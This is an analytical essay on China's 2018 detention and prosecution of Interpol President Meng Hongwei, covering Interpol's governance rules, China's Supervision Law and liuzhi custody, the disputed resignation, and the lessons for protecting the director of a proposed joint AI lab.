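# China's detention of Interpol President Meng Hongwei in 2018 and what it implies for a joint AI lab

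## Interpol, Meng Hongwei and the idea of a joint AI lab

In late September 2018 Meng Hongwei, president of the international police organization Interpol and a vice minister in China's police ministry, travelled to China and disappeared into custody. On 7 October the Chinese authorities announced that they were investigating him, and Interpol said it had received his resignation, effective immediately. A Chinese court later sentenced him to prison, and in December 2026 his wife was still urging Interpol to help find out whether he was alive, according to AP's *Wife of jailed Interpol president urges police body to demand proof* (2026).

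Whether Meng resigned voluntarily is disputed. Human Rights Watch (2018) asked why Interpol had accepted a resignation from someone in secret detention as voluntary. Jürgen Stock, then Interpol's Secretary General, said a month after the resignation that he had no reason to suspect "anything was forced or wrong". Human Rights Watch quoted this remark and replied sharply in *Interpol's Curious Unconcern About Its Disappeared Ex-Chief*.

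The case matters beyond Interpol because every international official has a home state, and most go back there from time to time. The same would be true of the head of a joint AI lab, a proposed organization in which several states would develop advanced AI together. How similar the two cases are depends on Meng's role at Interpol, which was smaller than headlines about Interpol's "chief" suggested.

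### What Interpol does and who runs it

Interpol, the International Criminal Police Organization, helps police in different countries work together. It has its headquarters in Lyon, France, and now has 196 members, up from 192 when Meng disappeared. Their police forces use a secure network to contact one another and search shared databases of names, fingerprints and stolen passports. Each country staffs a National Central Bureau with its own police officials to handle contact with the other members. The bureau is usually inside the ministry in charge of policing.

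Interpol cannot detain anyone, as Caixin Global's *Missing Interpol Chief Being Probed in China for Corruption* (2018) noted. It can circulate a red notice, a request to member countries to provisionally arrest a named person so that the country seeking them can request extradition. Governments file these requests, and some would like to file them against their critics. Interpol's constitution therefore bars it from any activity of a political, military, religious or racial character.

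Under the same constitution, which Interpol (1956) adopted in Vienna and amended several times up to 2008, the highest body is the General Assembly, where delegates from all the member countries meet once a year and each country has one vote. The Assembly elects a 13-member Executive Committee, made up of the president, three vice-presidents and nine other delegates, all from different countries. The committee supervises how the organization carries out the Assembly's decisions, prepares the Assembly's agenda and oversees the work of the Secretary General. A candidate for president needs two-thirds of the votes, or a simple majority if two ballots fail to produce that. The Assembly chooses the president from among its own delegates, so whoever wins has come to the meeting as the representative of a national police authority.

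Under Article 18 the president has three duties:

- to preside at meetings of the General Assembly and the Executive Committee and direct the discussions;
- to ensure that Interpol's activities conform with the decisions of those two bodies;
- to keep, as far as possible, in direct and constant contact with the Secretary General.

Article 20 adds the task of convening the committee. The second duty on the list is to see that other people's decisions take effect, and it carries no power to hire, spend or give orders to staff. Those powers belong to the Secretary General, who under Article 29 engages and directs the staff, administers the budget and organizes the permanent departments, following the directives of the Assembly and the committee. The committee proposes a candidate for Secretary General, and the Assembly approves the appointment, for five years at a time.

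In practice, the president chairs meetings and the Secretary General manages the organization. When the Assembly elected Meng's successor, Interpol (2018) described the president's job as chairing the Assembly and three committee meetings a year. It called Stock, the Secretary General, the senior full-time official who oversees the secretariat's daily work. Journalists often confused the two roles. CFJC Today's *Chinese official named head of Interpol, drawing criticism* (2016), an agency report on Meng's election, put Stock at the head of the Executive Committee, which the president chairs. It also described the presidency as largely symbolic but still influential.

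The presidency carries somewhat more power than "largely symbolic" suggests. The president chairs the committee that supervises the Secretary General and, in exceptional circumstances, may propose that the Assembly remove him. The president's influence there comes from chairing the committee and casting one of its thirteen votes. In October 2018, while Meng was missing, Interpol told reporters that the Secretary General, not Meng, was responsible for daily business, according to the South China Morning Post's *Missing Interpol president Meng Hongwei ‘under investigation’ in China*.

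The presidency is also part-time and unpaid, and the president keeps a full-time post in his or her national authority, according to Interpol's *Role of the President*. This arrangement continued after Meng's presidency. Interpol (2025) restated it for all 13 committee members in November 2025, when the Assembly elected Lucas Philippe of France as president and Wang Yong of China as vice-president for Asia.

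### Two rules on independence

Two articles of Interpol's constitution deal with independence from governments. Article 21 requires the thirteen members of the Executive Committee, including the president, to carry out their duties as representatives of Interpol and not of their own countries. The article places no matching obligation on the governments that employ them.

Article 30 bars the Secretary General and the staff from seeking or accepting instructions from any government or outside authority. Each member country undertakes to respect the exclusively international character of their duties and not to influence these officials, and must do its best to assist them. The article does not mention the president.

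So a government that pressured Stock would have broken its own undertaking, whereas one that pressured Meng would have been pushing him to break Article 21, though no provision of the constitution expressly forbade this. Article 9 would be a weak basis for inferring such a ban. It requires members to do all within their power to carry out the Assembly's decisions, which include the election of a president, but only so far as this is compatible with their own obligations, and that duty is far from a ban on pressuring the president.

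The difference fits the two jobs. A police official who keeps a full-time post at home takes instructions from his government every working day, so a rule against accepting any would make the post impossible to hold. Article 21 instead relies on him to keep his two roles separate. Whether he can depends a good deal on how his government treats officials who displease it.

### Meng's career and his election

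Meng was a career policeman. According to AP's *Missing Interpol president deeply rooted in China's security*, he was born in Harbin in 1953, earned a law degree at Peking University and rose through the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's national police, serving as an assistant to the minister and as head of its transport department. In 2004 he became a vice minister and head of Interpol's China branch. He therefore had twelve years' experience of Interpol from the national side before he became its president.

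His other posts were politically sensitive. The South China Morning Post's *The spectacular rise and fall of China’s Interpol chief Meng Hongwei* traced a decade of work in counterterrorism, including command of two joint drills in the western region of Xinjiang in 2006 and 2011. In 2013 he became the first head of the China Coast Guard, a force Beijing formed from four maritime agencies and used to assert its claims in disputed waters.

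Meng also had a compromising patron in Zhou Yongkang, who made him a vice minister and later oversaw China's whole security apparatus. Zhou was sentenced to life in prison in 2015, the most senior official to fall in President Xi Jinping's campaign against corruption. Schmitz drew attention to the link in *Detained In China, Interpol President Resigns Over Bribery Charges*, but it is easy to overstate, because Meng survived Zhou's fall by more than three years. The South China Morning Post's *China’s removal of Meng Hongwei completes reshaping of public security ministry* listed him among the few vice ministers of 2013 who stayed at the ministry and were promoted there. By 2018, though, he was the last of that group, and several of the newcomers around him had worked with Xi in the provinces.

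The General Assembly elected Meng over one rival in Bali on 10 November 2016. The ballot was secret and Interpol does not publish the figures, so outsiders cannot tell how wide his support was. His campaign speech to the delegates, *Address by Mr MENG Hongwei* (Meng, 2016), opened with a Chinese children's song about handing a lost penny to a policeman. The rest was cautious. He said Interpol should keep to its principles, adapt its working methods, and do more for countries with weak police forces. Interpol's announcement of the result gave his Chinese title and his four-year term. He was Interpol's first Chinese president, and he remained vice minister of public security, which the rules allowed and even expected. Unlike many part-time chairmen, he worked from the Lyon headquarters, so a serving Chinese vice minister lived in France for much of the time.

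### Hopes and fears

China's state media presented the election as the world's "full recognition" of the country's law enforcement, the South China Morning Post later recalled. The government also had a practical interest in Interpol, because it wanted to bring back officials who had fled abroad while facing corruption charges. In April 2014 it had given Interpol a list of its 100 most wanted, and about a third had returned by the time of the vote, CFJC Today reported. In September 2017 Meng hosted the General Assembly in Beijing, where Xi gave the keynote speech, promised Interpol more support, and sat next to Meng.

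Human rights groups saw the same interest as a reason for concern. In Amnesty International's *Chinese Government Security Official Named New Head of Interpol* (2016), Nicholas Bequelin, the group's East Asia director, called Meng's election alarming because China had long tried to use Interpol to arrest dissidents and refugees abroad. He asked for close scrutiny of the notices Interpol issued at China's request. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch expected the election to encourage abuses.

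Human Rights Watch (2017) raised this worry with Stock in a letter just before the Beijing assembly. The letter described two people whom China had pursued through red notices. Dolkun Isa, a campaigner for the Uyghur minority, had refugee status in Germany from 1996 and later became a German citizen, but police in South Korea and Italy detained him when he travelled, which he blamed on the notice. Wang Zaigang, a democracy activist, had moved to the United States, where immigration officers arrested him in June 2016 because of a notice about a hospital building contract. A US court later granted him asylum. The letter ended with four questions. The last was how Interpol would ensure that Meng, who was also a leader of China's police, did not use the presidency to help his government pursue dissidents around the world. Human Rights Watch has since written that it never received a reply.

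The question was fair, but the two cases are weak evidence about Meng himself. Isa had learned of his notice in 1999, and Wang was arrested five months before the vote in Bali. Later events, if anything, point the other way. In February 2018, while Meng was president, Interpol deleted the notice against Isa, to Beijing's dismay, as Human Rights Watch acknowledged. Schmitz gave a somewhat different account, in which China sought a notice against an exiled Uyghur activist that year and other members blocked it. In both accounts, the Chinese government failed to get its way in a case it cared about while its own vice minister was president. This is not very surprising, because Article 18 gives a president little power.

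All these objections concerned what China might do through Meng, not what it might do to him. Both were possible because he remained a Chinese official subject to Chinese discipline.

The one public sign of trouble came in April 2018, when Meng lost his seat on the Communist Party committee of the Ministry of Public Security without explanation. The South China Morning Post called this committee the ministry's real decision-making body, and in 2013 all the vice ministers had sat on it. Meng kept his title and went on receiving foreign visitors for the ministry, the last of them on 23 August. AP suggested that either his political fortunes were declining or he was nearing retirement, since at 64 he had almost reached the age at which senior officials begin to step down. Retirement was a reasonable explanation at the time. Human Rights Watch nonetheless argued that the detention should not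 have blindsided Interpol, because Xi's anti-corruption campaign was political and any official in China was vulnerable to it. Since that argument did not depend on the lost seat, anyone could have made it on the day Meng was elected Interpol president.

### A joint AI lab and its director

Human Rights Watch extended its warning to other bodies with senior Chinese officials, naming the United Nations, the World Trade Organization and the International Court of Justice. A joint AI lab would have more to lose than most of these. Its director would have authority over the staff and, unless the founders arranged otherwise, over access to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Copying leaves the original in place, so the lab might not notice the theft, and no later ruling or apology would recover the copy. A home state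 that could threaten the director, or relatives still living there, could therefore get the lab's most valuable possession without breaking in.

In this respect the director would resemble Stock more than Meng. When China detained Meng, Interpol lost a chairman, and its senior vice-president, Kim Jong-yang of South Korea, took over the chair while Stock went on running the organization. Pressure on a director would affect the staff, the budget and the machines, and the government applying it might well prefer the director to stay in office and say nothing. A director would probably also have better legal protection than Meng, as a full-time official covered by a rule like Article 30 and with no ministry at home to answer to. But Article 30 is a promise by governments, and it would do little to protect a director whose own government had decided to break it.

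## How China detained, tried and imprisoned him

### The disappearance

Meng travelled to China in September 2018, his last trip as president of Interpol, but accounts differ on when he left. He left Lyon, where he was posted, on 25 September, according to Human Rights Watch and to The New Arab's *China confirms detention of Interpol chief, announces his resignation*. In a more detailed itinerary, he flew out of Stockholm on 18 September and landed in China the next day. French authorities said only that he had boarded a plane and arrived, according to the Associated Press' *Interpol asks China for information on its missing president*.

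The earlier dates for Meng's journey are more likely than 25 September. Reports of them include a route and a day of arrival, whereas 25 September is the day he last messaged his wife, Grace Meng, and reporters who knew little else could easily have mistaken his last contact for his departure. The journey from Lyon also takes most of a day, so if he had left on the 25th, he would have sent those messages on the way or very soon after landing. This is possible, and the later date better fits his wife's statement that she had heard nothing since he left Lyon at the end of September. The earlier dates are also hard to reconcile with early press reports that discipline officials took him away as soon as he landed, because he would still have had a phone six days into custody. He may have been free for the first few days.

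On 25 September Meng messaged his wife to wait for his call, then sent a knife emoji, which she took as a sign of danger. On 4 October she reported him missing to the police in Lyon (OCCRP, *China Detains Interpol Head Over Bribery Allegations*, 2018), and French officials made the disappearance public a day later.

On Sunday 7 October she told a press conference that she feared for him, and showed reporters the last message on her phone. Less than an hour later, the Communist Party's discipline commission announced that he was under investigation, according to Euronews (2018). The one-line notice said only that he was suspected of violating the law. The New Arab dated it to early Monday, Chinese time, which is why some accounts give 8 October. Interpol announced his resignation later on Sunday.

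China had said nothing for twelve days after his last message when it broke its silence in the middle of the night. The timing suggests that the press conference forced China to respond, though French police and Interpol had also been asking questions since the Friday, and any of these might have been enough. In the commentary *Meng Hongwei on a knife edge*, Sieren (2018), a journalist who had long lived in Beijing, wrote that neither Meng's wife nor Interpol's Secretary General had received any information until then, which he called a snub to Interpol.

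### Custody under the Supervision Law

The National Supervisory Commission, China's anti-corruption agency for public officials, investigated Meng. China created it in March 2018, and it shares staff with the Communist Party's discipline commission. It holds suspects without access to a lawyer in a form of custody called liuzhi (roughly "retention"). Human Rights Watch judged in October 2018 that Meng was probably in liuzhi, and the later course of the case fits that judgment.

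Liuzhi replaced an older practice called shuanggui, in which the party's discipline commission locked up party members with no specific legal basis. In a 2016 report on shuanggui, Human Rights Watch described beatings, prolonged sleep deprivation, stress positions and the withholding of food and water. Suspects typically confessed before they entered the criminal justice system, where courts convicted them and often imposed long sentences.

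The new system has a statutory basis in the *Supervision Law of the People's Republic of China*, which the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted on 20 March 2018, six months before Meng vanished. In the law's official English text, liuzhi is simply "detention".

Under Article 15, the commission and its local branches supervise officials of the party, the government, the legislatures, the courts and the prosecution service, as well as managers of state-owned companies and of state-run bodies in education, research, culture, health and sport. They also supervise anyone else who performs public duties. The law therefore covers a vice minister, and it makes no exception for officials who also hold an international post. Article 22 extends custody to people implicated in bribery or in a joint offence, so a private businessman who pays a bribe can be held in liuzhi along with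 the official who takes it.

Before detaining anyone, investigators must already have established some of the facts and evidence of a serious offence, and must still have important matters to look into. One of four further conditions must also hold:

- the case is major or complicated;
- the suspect may flee or commit suicide;
- the suspect may collude with others, or fabricate or destroy evidence;
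- the suspect may obstruct the investigation in some other way.

The first condition alone would cover almost any case against a vice minister.

Under Article 43, the leaders of the commission handling the case decide on custody collectively, without a judge or prosecutor. City and county commissions need approval from the level above, and provincial commissions report their decisions to the national one for the record. When the National Supervisory Commission itself runs the case, as it did with Meng, no higher commission exists to approve custody. Custody may last three months, and in "exceptional circumstances" the commission may extend it once, by up to three months.

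Article 44 requires the commission to tell the detainee's family and employer within 24 hours. It may delay if telling them could impede the investigation, for example if someone might destroy evidence, tamper with witnesses or coordinate testimony. Once the danger has passed, it must inform them immediately. The commission itself judges whether the danger exists, and the law sets no limit on the delay. The one-line notice about Meng gave no reason for the earlier silence. Interpol had an even weaker claim to be told than his wife did, because the law requires the commission to tell the detainee's "work entity", and Meng's paid job was at the Ministry of Public Security.

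Detainees have some protections on paper. The law bans threats, beatings and obtaining evidence by fraud, and requires at least two investigators to be present. The commission must provide food, rest and medical care, and record interrogations in full on audio and video. Illegally obtained evidence may not be the basis for a case. But the law does not give the suspect a lawyer. If a detainee is held too long, he or a close relative may complain, but the complaint goes first to the commission holding him.

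The recordings are the most promising of these safeguards, but their main weakness, as Human Rights Watch pointed out, is that the commission does not have to show them to the detainee. The group described the first reported death in liuzhi, of a 45-year-old driver for a local government who died in May 2018 after 26 days in custody. His family said that his body was "black and blue" and asked to see the tapes, but the authorities refused. The case shows that a family can have grounds to suspect abuse and no way to check, though it cannot show how investigators treated Meng, whose rank and fame may have given them reason to be careful.

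When the commission's investigators consider the facts clear and the evidence sufficient, they send the file and a prosecution proposal to the procuratorate, China's prosecution service. From that point, the ordinary criminal procedure law governs the suspect's custody. Prosecutors can send the file back for more investigation at most twice, for a month each time. To drop the case, they need permission from the procuratorate one level up, and the commission can ask for a decision to drop it to be reconsidered.

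Article 31 affects how suspects behave before their cases go to prosecutors. The commission may recommend leniency if a suspect voluntarily admits guilt, accepts punishment and meets one of several other conditions, such as cooperating fully, confessing to crimes the investigators did not know about, or handing over the proceeds. The same commission controls the detainee's daily life and decides whether to extend his custody.

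### The 2025 revision and the numbers held

China has since allowed longer custody. The legislature's standing committee adopted the National People's Congress' *Supervision Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)* (2024) on 25 December 2024, and it took effect on 1 June 2025. China Daily's *Revised anti-graft law stresses supervisory procedures* (2024) reports that if six months are not enough and the suspect may face ten or more years in prison, the National Supervisory Commission can approve another two months. The total can now reach 14 months in some circumstances, such as when investigators discover further offences, according to Caixin's *China Bolsters Graft Watchdog With New Powers* (2025).

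The revision also added three lesser measures: compulsory appearance, orders to remain available for investigation, and "custodial care". Caixin described them as alternatives or additions to liuzhi, and in principle they could spare some suspects full liuzhi. Article 5 of the law now also obliges the commissions to respect and protect human rights, which the 2018 text did not mention. Still, Meng's sentence was well over ten years, so someone in his position today could spend at least eight months in liuzhi, compared with the six-month limit he faced.

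The official figures show no sign that the milder measures have replaced liuzhi. In his work report of 12 January 2026, Li Xi, who heads the party's discipline commission, said that discipline and supervision bodies across the country placed 47,000 people in liuzhi in 2025 (reprinted in *清风物语*, the bulletin of the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2026). The figure was 38,000 in 2024 and 26,000 in 2023. The new measures were available for only seven months of 2025, so it is too early to rule out a later effect.

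Most investigations do not involve liuzhi. The same bodies opened 1.012 million cases in 2025, with fewer than five people put in liuzhi for every hundred cases. They opened cases against 181 officials of the senior rank that the party's central leadership manages directly, and put 313 of the system's own staff in liuzhi. Investigations of vice ministers are therefore fairly regular in China. Meng's was unusual because he held a post abroad and his wife spoke to reporters.

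Estimates of the total since 2018 are rougher. Radio Free Asia's *How China holds officials in secret, solitary detention* (2025) put it at about 200,000 people in March 2025. A year later, the campaign group Safeguard Defenders estimated more than 200,000 cases. If the first estimate was about right, the 47,000 detentions of 2025 would have brought the total close to 250,000.

### From custody to sentence

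China stripped Meng of his positions while he was in custody. On 26 October 2018 he lost his seat in the country's top political advisory body. On 27 March 2019 the party's discipline commission and the National Supervisory Commission announced that they had expelled him from the party and removed him from all his posts. By then the commission had handed his case to prosecutors, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2019). Expulsion is usually the last step before trial, according to the Associated Press (2019).

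Human Rights Watch counted six months from 25 September and concluded that the legal limit on his custody ran out on 25 March, two days before the expulsion. If he landed on 19 September and officials detained him on arrival, the limit ran out on 19 March, and the commission may have held him illegally for several days, depending on when it handed over the case. Either way, it used, or nearly used, the full period that the law reserves for exceptional circumstances.

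The expulsion notice accused Meng of "confronting the Party" and of having "pilfered government money" to pay for his family's luxurious lifestyle. His wife called the allegations vague and uncorroborated, and said in a statement quoted by Hong Kong Free Press that the authorities had neither formulated actual charges nor produced evidence. This was accurate at the time. The first public legal accusation came on 24 April 2019, when Meng had been missing for seven months and China's highest prosecution office said it had decided to arrest him on suspicion of accepting bribes.

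On 20 June 2019 he pleaded guilty to taking bribes worth about 14.5 million yuan, or $2.11 million. On 21 January 2020 the No. 1 Intermediate Court in Tianjin sentenced him to 13 years and 6 months in prison and fined him 2 million yuan. The court said he accepted the verdict and would not appeal.

According to AP, the court said Meng had admitted abusing his position as vice minister of public security, maritime police chief and in other offices in China. It said he had often done favours in return for the money and had used his influence with other officials. He had been vice minister since 2004 and had led the coast guard from 2013 to 2017, so the charges covered posts he held well before his election in Bali as well as during his presidency. None of the offices named was at Interpol, and China did not accuse him of selling red notices or of taking money for anything else he did as president.

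Meng was convicted of taking bribes but not, as far as reports of the trial show, of the separate offence of spending public funds on his family. Prosecutors may have lacked proof of the second offence, or the party may have included the accusation for effect. The French press had reported early on that Meng was also suspected of favouring a company in a cybersecurity contract. Public accounts of the verdict do not show whether this was part of the bribery case.

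### Why China prosecuted him

The court found that Meng took bribes. The Ministry of Public Security described the investigation in political terms as well. Grace Meng says that her husband is innocent and that the party punished him for urging reform. Someone can take bribes and still be prosecuted for political reasons, so the court and Grace Meng directly contradict each other only on whether he is guilty.

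The court's account is the most specific, and includes a sum, the offices and the kind of favour. It rests on Meng's own admission and on evidence the commission collected, which the Supervision Law allows courts to use in criminal trials. China has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot check who paid him, when, or for what. Sieren predicted in October 2018 that the public would eventually learn the exact charges but would probably never know for certain whether they were justified, and so far he has been right.

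On 8 October 2018, a few hours after the first notice and before any trial, the ministry announced that the investigation concerned bribes and that Meng "only had himself to blame". It called the action against him correct and wise, and linked it to the need to eliminate the "poisonous influence" of Zhou Yongkang, Meng's disgraced former patron. OCCRP noted that the statement listed no specific bribery charges. Grace Meng has denied that her husband and Zhou were ever close.

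This statement is good evidence that the leadership wanted police officers to see the case as part of a purge of one man's network, and as a matter of loyalty as well as honesty. It is weaker evidence of why the investigation began, since a ministry embarrassed by its own vice minister had every reason to blame his patron Zhou, who was already in prison. The statement also doesn't rule out real bribery, since officials who owed their careers to Zhou might well have taken bribes as he did.

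The ministry also accused Meng of wilfulness. Zhu Lijia, an expert on public administration, thought this might mean he had not strictly followed the party line. The phrase about confronting the party in the expulsion notice could mean the same thing, or it could equally mean that he had refused to cooperate with investigators.

Grace Meng has given the fullest account of a political motive. In a 2021 interview she called the charges trumped up and said her husband had used his high-profile position to push for change. She said the leadership held two views of how to deal with corruption: the present campaign, or a move towards constitutional democracy, which would tackle the problem at its root. She said China had turned this political disagreement into a criminal case.

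Meng's wife bases her claim on what she knew of her husband. She is better placed than any outsider to know what he thought, but she also has every reason to defend him, and no letter, speech or colleague has publicly confirmed that he argued for the reforms she describes. His known speeches are cautious, but that is weak evidence against her, since a vice minister who favoured constitutional democracy would hardly have said so in public. Still, her claim about reform has less support than the broader claim that the prosecution was political, for which one can at least cite the ministry's own words.

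### What the guilty plea can prove

A guilty plea is evidence of guilt only to the extent that an innocent person would be unlikely to make it. It can be strong evidence in an ordinary trial, where the defendant has a lawyer and a real chance of acquittal. But a commission had held Meng for about six months without a lawyer, and it could recommend leniency if he confessed. Even if nobody had physically mistreated him, an innocent man in that position might reasonably have decided, as a guilty man would, that confessing was his best option. His plea is therefore weak evidence of guilt.

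Nearly three months passed between Meng's handover from liuzhi to prosecutors and his plea, so he could in theory have withdrawn whatever he had told the commission before he appeared in court. But the same state still held him, and retracting a confession would have put any leniency at risk. Human Rights Watch recalled the case of Bo Xilai, a former Politburo member whom the media reported to have been in shuanggui. Bo later said that he had confessed under "improper pressure", and a court sentenced him to life in prison. His case differed from Meng's in many ways, but any senior official would have known the outcome.

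In October 2018, Human Rights Watch predicted that investigators would hold Meng until they had coerced him into confessing, and that he would then receive a summary trial and a harsh sentence. Meng did confess and receive a long sentence, but he could have confessed because he was guilty, so these outcomes do not establish coercion. His decision not to appeal does not establish it either, since he could have made that decision for the same reason.

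Public apologies after a disappearance were familiar in China that year. The film star Fan Bingbing vanished in July 2018. She reappeared in October, telling her 62 million social media followers that she was deeply ashamed and promising to do her best to pay more than $100 million in back taxes and fines. Sieren mentioned her case alongside Meng's. The authorities may have been right about her taxes, but her apology is weak evidence of that, just as Meng's plea is weak evidence of his guilt.

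The law required the commission to record every interrogation, so if it complied, China has recordings that would show how Meng came to confess. Bank records, or testimony from the people who supposedly paid him, could confirm the bribes without relying on his word. As long as China withholds this material, the plea shows little more than that Meng stopped contesting the case. Bribery remains plausible, because the charges are ordinary and a senior policeman in a system with weak outside controls had plenty of opportunity. It is also plausible that the commission pursued him rather than another corrupt official for political reasons. Any organization whose chief disappears in this way will face the same uncertainty, and it will have to act in the first days, long before a verdict.

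### His status in December 2026

Grace Meng has had no contact with her husband since he sent her a knife emoji. In the autumn of 2018, Chinese diplomats told her they had a letter from him, the South China Morning Post reported. She did not trust them enough to collect it alone, so she asked for a lawyer and reporters to be present at any meeting, and for the letter to go to the French police. The diplomats did not reply to her conditions.

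Under Article 44 of the Supervision Law, each day in liuzhi counts as one day of a prison sentence. If the authorities have held Meng continuously since September 2018 and do not reduce his term, he is due for release around March 2032, when he will be 78. His twin sons, who were seven in the spring of 2019, have grown up in France without him.

In December 2026, AP asked China's foreign and justice ministries about Meng's status and whether he had been allowed to communicate with his family. Neither ministry answered. His wife says the Chinese authorities have never told her anything about his health or whether he is still alive.

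## How his resignation took effect under Interpol's rules

### What reached Lyon on 7 October

Meng's presidency ended on Sunday 7 October 2018, when Interpol's General Secretariat in Lyon "received the resignation of Mr Meng Hongwei as President of INTERPOL with immediate effect", according to Interpol's *Media statement concerning the resignation of Mr Meng Hongwei* (2018). The rest of the statement was about who would take over. Interpol did not disclose who had sent the resignation, whether Meng had signed anything, or what reason he had given.

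The Chinese government almost certainly sent the resignation. Human Rights Watch wrote that Chinese authorities transmitted it without revealing where Meng was, and Hong Kong Free Press reported that China informed Interpol of it. At a press conference in Lyon on 8 November, Stock similarly described a country telling Interpol that the president was resigning.

The order of events on that Sunday, 7 October, is less clear. The party's discipline commission announced that day that Meng was under investigation. Interpol said the resignation arrived the same day but did not give the hour, so it may have come shortly before or shortly after the announcement. According to Hong Kong Free Press, China told Interpol about the resignation before it accused Meng of taking bribes, but that accusation came only on 8 October, so the report does not show which came first on the 7th. Interpol told the public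 about the resignation only after China had confirmed the investigation.

There is no sign that anyone at Interpol spoke to Meng. The South China Morning Post's *Interpol can’t investigate Chinese president’s disappearance* reports that in November Stock was still "encouraging" Beijing to provide information about Meng's location and legal status. If a colleague had talked to Meng freely in October, Interpol would at least have known where he was. A short call with a guard in the room is possible, but Stock would have had good reason to mention it when he told reporters he did not suspect force.

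Meng has never been able to give his own account in public, so the dispute between Stock and Human Rights Watch over duress rests on circumstantial evidence. He could have resigned willingly, as officials under investigation often do, and he had little reason to keep the presidency if he expected to go to prison. But he was detained by a state that wanted him to resign, and he could not safely refuse. Interpol could not tell from a message delivered by his captors whether he had resigned willingly.

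### The rules in force in 2018

Interpol's 1956 constitution, which the General Assembly had last amended in Beijing in 2017, contained almost nothing on how a president resigns. It did not require a signature, a notice period or a particular recipient, and it gave no one the power to accept or refuse a resignation. Interpol's announcement that it had "received" Meng's resignation was therefore accurate. When Stock later argued that Interpol had to accept the resignation, he was describing the organization's attitude to it, because the rules did not provide for formal acceptance.

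Under Article 23, if a member of the Executive Committee resigned or died, the General Assembly elected a replacement to serve the rest of the term. Meng had won a four-year term in 2016, so his successor could serve only until 2020. The article also provided that no member of the committee "may remain in office should he cease to be a delegate to the Organization".

In Article 23, a lower-case "delegate" is a member of a national delegation to the General Assembly. The constitution uses "Delegate" with a capital letter for the nine ordinary members of the Executive Committee. Each member country appoints its own delegates, and Interpol has no say in the choice. The constitution does not require a government to give reasons for dropping a delegate.

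China could therefore end Meng's presidency without his cooperation. Even if he had smuggled out a note on 8 October saying that he had not resigned and would not, the Chinese authorities could have replied that he no longer belonged to their delegation, and the second sentence of Article 23 would have required him to leave office. The Assembly, which had elected him, would have had no vote on his departure, and Meng could not have demanded a hearing.

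One objection to this reading is that delegations exist for meetings. Under Interpol's *General Regulations* (1956), members notify the Secretary General of the composition of their delegations, so a lawyer for Meng could have argued that he remained a delegate until China named a delegation without him. That would have extended his presidency by six weeks at most, because the next session was due to open in Dubai on 18 November. It is also unclear whether China ever formally withdrew him as a delegate. The main evidence that it did is Stock's paraphrase of what a country might tell Interpol, which included the words "he's not a delegate of the country anymore". China did not announce Meng's removal from all his posts until March 2019, so he may still have been a vice minister on paper when he ceased to be president, although a vice minister need not be a delegate.

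Article 41 of the General Regulations, rather than the constitution, determined who would chair meetings in the meantime. If the president can no longer perform the duties of the office "for any reason whatsoever", during a session or between sessions, the senior vice-president temporarily takes over. If all the vice-presidents are absent, the other members of the Executive Committee choose one of the nine Delegates. The Assembly revised the wording in 2021 to cover presidents of either sex, without changing the rule.

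Article 41 did not require Meng to resign before Kim Jong-yang could take over. A president in secret custody cannot preside, so Kim could have become acting president on the day Interpol concluded that Meng was out of reach. Kim's role would have been equally temporary whether Meng had resigned, fallen ill or vanished. Interpol needed the resignation, or a withdrawal by China, only to create a vacancy that the Assembly could fill in Dubai.

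### Stock's argument and what duress would change

Stock defended Interpol's position. Hong Kong Free Press quoted him as saying that Interpol had to accept that China was "taking sovereign decisions", as it would with any other country. If a state reported that an investigation was under way, that the president was resigning and that he was no longer its delegate, he said, Interpol could only accept this.

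The argument is partly sound. Interpol's constitution leaves the choice of delegates to each country, and Article 23 automatically ends a president's term if he stops being a delegate. If China did tell Interpol that Meng was no longer a delegate, Stock was right that his presidency was over, whatever the reasons for the decision.

The resignation is another matter, because only the person who holds an office can resign from it. A government can dismiss or withdraw an official, but if the decision was China's, Meng did not resign. Stock put the two matters together in one sentence, which made his weaker claim, about the resignation, sound more convincing. Sovereignty also does not support his remark that he had no reason to suspect force. That was a judgment about facts, and he told the same reporters that he had no further details.

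Duress would still have made some difference. If the resignation was void and China had not yet withdrawn Meng, he legally remained president after 7 October, with Kim standing in for him, and the election in Dubai would have filled a seat that was not vacant. The practical stakes were small because China could have fixed the problem with a single letter withdrawing him, but it would then have had to state openly that it was removing him. A resignation let Beijing remove an elected international official while appearing to have done nothing, and let Interpol treat the matter as its president's personal decision. Whether Meng was forced to resign therefore matters a good deal for judging how China and Interpol behaved, even though it made very little difference to whether he could have kept his office.

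### Resignations under pressure

International organizations have much more experience with this problem among their staff. Employees generally cannot sue these organizations in national courts, so they take disputes to special administrative tribunals. Some of those disputes concern whether an employee left freely. Duress was among the issues as early as the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Barakat v. International Labour Organization* (1965), a case about an official's outside activities, disciplinary sanctions and resignation.

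A departure by consent requires real consent. Laurence Fauth, a lawyer who represents international civil servants, described a case against the Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The Fund had led an employee to believe that her work was not good enough, and she signed a separation agreement. The tribunal held that the Fund had abused its authority and put her under unlawful pressure, which "vitiated her consent", so her signature did not count as agreement. It ordered the Fund to reinstate her within a month and pay her lost salary, with 20% interest if it missed the deadline.

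The pressure in that case was mild compared with secret detention. If a misleading account of someone's performance can undo a signed agreement, a resignation made in detention should be much easier to undo. But the comparison has two limits. First, the Global Fund itself had applied the pressure, and the tribunal could order it to put things right. A tribunal has no such power over a government that is holding an employee, and the ruling does not settle what an organization owes someone whom a third party has coerced. Second, Meng was not an employee, and Interpol's constitution gave him no tribunal to complain to. Even if a tribunal had annulled his resignation, China could have ended his presidency again the next day under the second sentence of Article 23.

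The United Nations has a more practical safeguard in its staff rules. Rule 9.2, in the United Nations' *Separation from service*, defines a resignation as a separation that the staff member initiates. Staff must give written notice, normally three months for continuing appointments and 30 days for fixed-term ones, and the Secretary-General may agree to a shorter period. The Secretary-General may also require a staff member to submit the resignation in person for it to be acceptable. There is no reason to use this power in ordinary cases, but it is useful when a government claims to speak for someone whom nobody else can reach.

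### Liviu Bota

Something very similar happened to the United Nations in the 1980s. Liviu Bota, a Romanian, was the first director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva, which never had more than ten people in his time. Secretary-General Kurt Waldheim had appointed him in 1980. Bota recalled in UNIDIR's *Reflections* (2020) that he had not applied for the job and did not have his country's formal backing.

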